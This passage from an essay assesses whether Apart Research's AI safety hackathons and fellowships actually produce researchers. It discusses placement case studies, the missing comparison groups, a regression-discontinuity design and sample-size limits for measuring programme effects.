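Jawhar's case is the best evidence that the weekend itself led to a job. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and participants in its hackathon with Apart created tasks for testing them. Apart Research wrote that an unnamed serial entrepreneur, almost certainly Jawhar, joined METR's technical staff largely because of this event. He worked on a project in Apart's lab only afterwards, and presented it at ICLR in 2025. METR took part in the event and was hiring, so the weekend worked much like a job trial. The event had little to do with interpretability, so the case is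 stronger evidence about hackathons in general than about interpretability hackathons.

Quirke, Neo and Marks later worked together on *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke, Neo and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for studying how models turn plain-language requests into database queries. Two people who had entered separate interpretability weekends in 2023 were still doing interpretability research two years later, now as collaborators, and a count of placements would not show this lasting contact.

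Testimonials from Apart's fellows mostly credit the programme that followed the hackathon. One unnamed fellow remembered the hackathon as a "tough weekend" with little progress, and wrote that any job they got in AI safety would be thanks to Apart's lab. Another, an undergraduate, said the fellowship had helped turn a rough hackathon entry into a conference paper. Apart chose these testimonials, and the career cases come from what it calls its best case studies, so the placement rate is a better guide to what usually happens to participants.

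### Would they have got there anyway?

Some strong entrants were already researchers. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, from the model-editing team, has a PhD in quantum optics and became Apart's research director. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, who solved Casper's puzzles, were not beginners either.

Hobbhahn's later career could also easily be credited to the sprint instead of MATS. He went on to lead Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, but he had joined MATS in the winter before the April 2023 sprint and has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Programmes often share participants, so each can list the same person's job as its own result. Christopher Clay's dataset of more than 600 fellowship alumni includes 52 from Apart, of whom six had done another fellowship beforehand and nine did another one later.

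The evidence lacks a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, examined what 17 programmes, including Apart, MATS and ARENA, publish about their results. None had published a comparison group of any kind, and only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking the participants.

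She points out that a placement adds someone to the field only if that person would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have filled the job with someone equally good. If half of Apart's 30 placements meet the first condition, and half of those meet the second, the gain is seven or eight people. These fractions are invented, since nobody has measured either one.

Some evidence suggests that many participants would have entered the field without a sprint. In a MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway. The November 2022 sprint participants seemed similarly motivated, since they put their chance of working on interpretability at over 50% before the weekend. Interpretability is also unusually easy to learn alone.

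A programme can still help people who would have entered AI safety anyway if it gets them there sooner. Marks's estimate of 1.5 to 2 years is a claim of this kind. Ryan Kidd of MATS made the same argument in the discussion below the audit, describing his programme's main goal as getting talented people into AI safety as fast as possible. Saving a year matters a lot if people in the field expect to have little time, but it is a smaller benefit than adding a whole career, and a count of placements can't show which of the two a programme achieved.

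### Finding people or training them

Apart would reply to much of this that the purpose of the hackathons is to find able people. It says it uses high-volume hackathons "to filter for talent" and deliberately appeals to people with experience in science and engineering. On this view, Jawhar was a success because he was already good. METR got an employee it might not have found otherwise, and it learned more from a weekend of his work than it would have from a CV.

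This is a good reply to the complaint that sprints don't teach much, but it needs evidence that weekend results predict who does good research later. Even experts find this hard to predict. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, first early on and then in retrospect. The average barely changed, but individual ratings moved by well over a point on a ten-point scale, and the senior researcher had first rated the two strongest people "somewhat above average" and "below average". A sprint judge with half an hour per report knows much less about each person.

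The field may also need experienced people more than beginners. In a review that Thomas-Walters also cites, Weronika Żurek concluded that AI safety is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grant-makers, and estimated that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone. If so, sprints are most useful when they attract people like Quirke, who bring a scarce skill from elsewhere.

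Apart could use its existing records to test how well its sprints identify promising researchers. It could take the judges' scores from old sprints and look up who was publishing or working in the field 18 months later. If high scorers did better than low scorers with similar CVs, the scores would provide information that CVs do not. But Apart invites the best teams into its follow-on programmes, which may improve their prospects, so it would have to compare only people it did not invite.

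To measure the effect of training, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the acceptance cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be almost equally able, so a jump in later success at the cutoff is probably due to the programme. In an invented example, 30% of all fellows and 5% of all rejected applicants work in AI safety after 18 months, a gap of 25 points. If the rate is 24% just above the cutoff and 20% just below it, the fellowship adds about 4 points for people near the cutoff. Most of the remaining gap is then due to the fellowship selecting stronger applicants, unless it helps the strongest applicants more.

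Someone who selects applicants for ML4Good, another AI safety training programme, objected in the same discussion that such programmes run mainly for their few best participants, who may achieve more than all the others combined. Comparing applicants just above and below the admission line leaves these people out. This does limit the method, because a study could find that the programme does little for borderline applicants and still miss a large effect on the best ones.

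Small sample sizes are a more practical obstacle. Even a simple comparison needs about 120 people in each group to detect a rise from 15% to 30% in the share with a job in the field. Apart had supported fewer fellows than that in total by late 2025. Regression discontinuity needs even more people, so Thomas-Walters recommends pooling data from several programmes.

By the same calculation, studying the effect of the weekend alone looks impractical. Doubling the chance of a job from 1% to 2% would be a very good result for a sprint, but a study would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect it. Sprints also accept everyone, so there are no rejected applicants to compare participants with. A popular local site could hold a lottery among suitable applicants, as Bogotá might have done when it had more applicants than places. But anyone who lost could still join online, so the comparison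 would measure the effect of the venue more than the effect of the sprint.

Skill is easier to measure than employment, because every participant can take a test. An organiser could give a short practical test to a random half of the participants on Friday and to the other half on Monday. Participants might have to find which layer of a small model matters for a given answer and name one way their conclusion could be wrong. If nearly everyone in the Monday group took the test and the group did clearly better, the weekend would have taught them something. Repeating the test six months later, and also giving it to people who had wanted to attend but lost a lottery for a place, would show whether the skill lasted.
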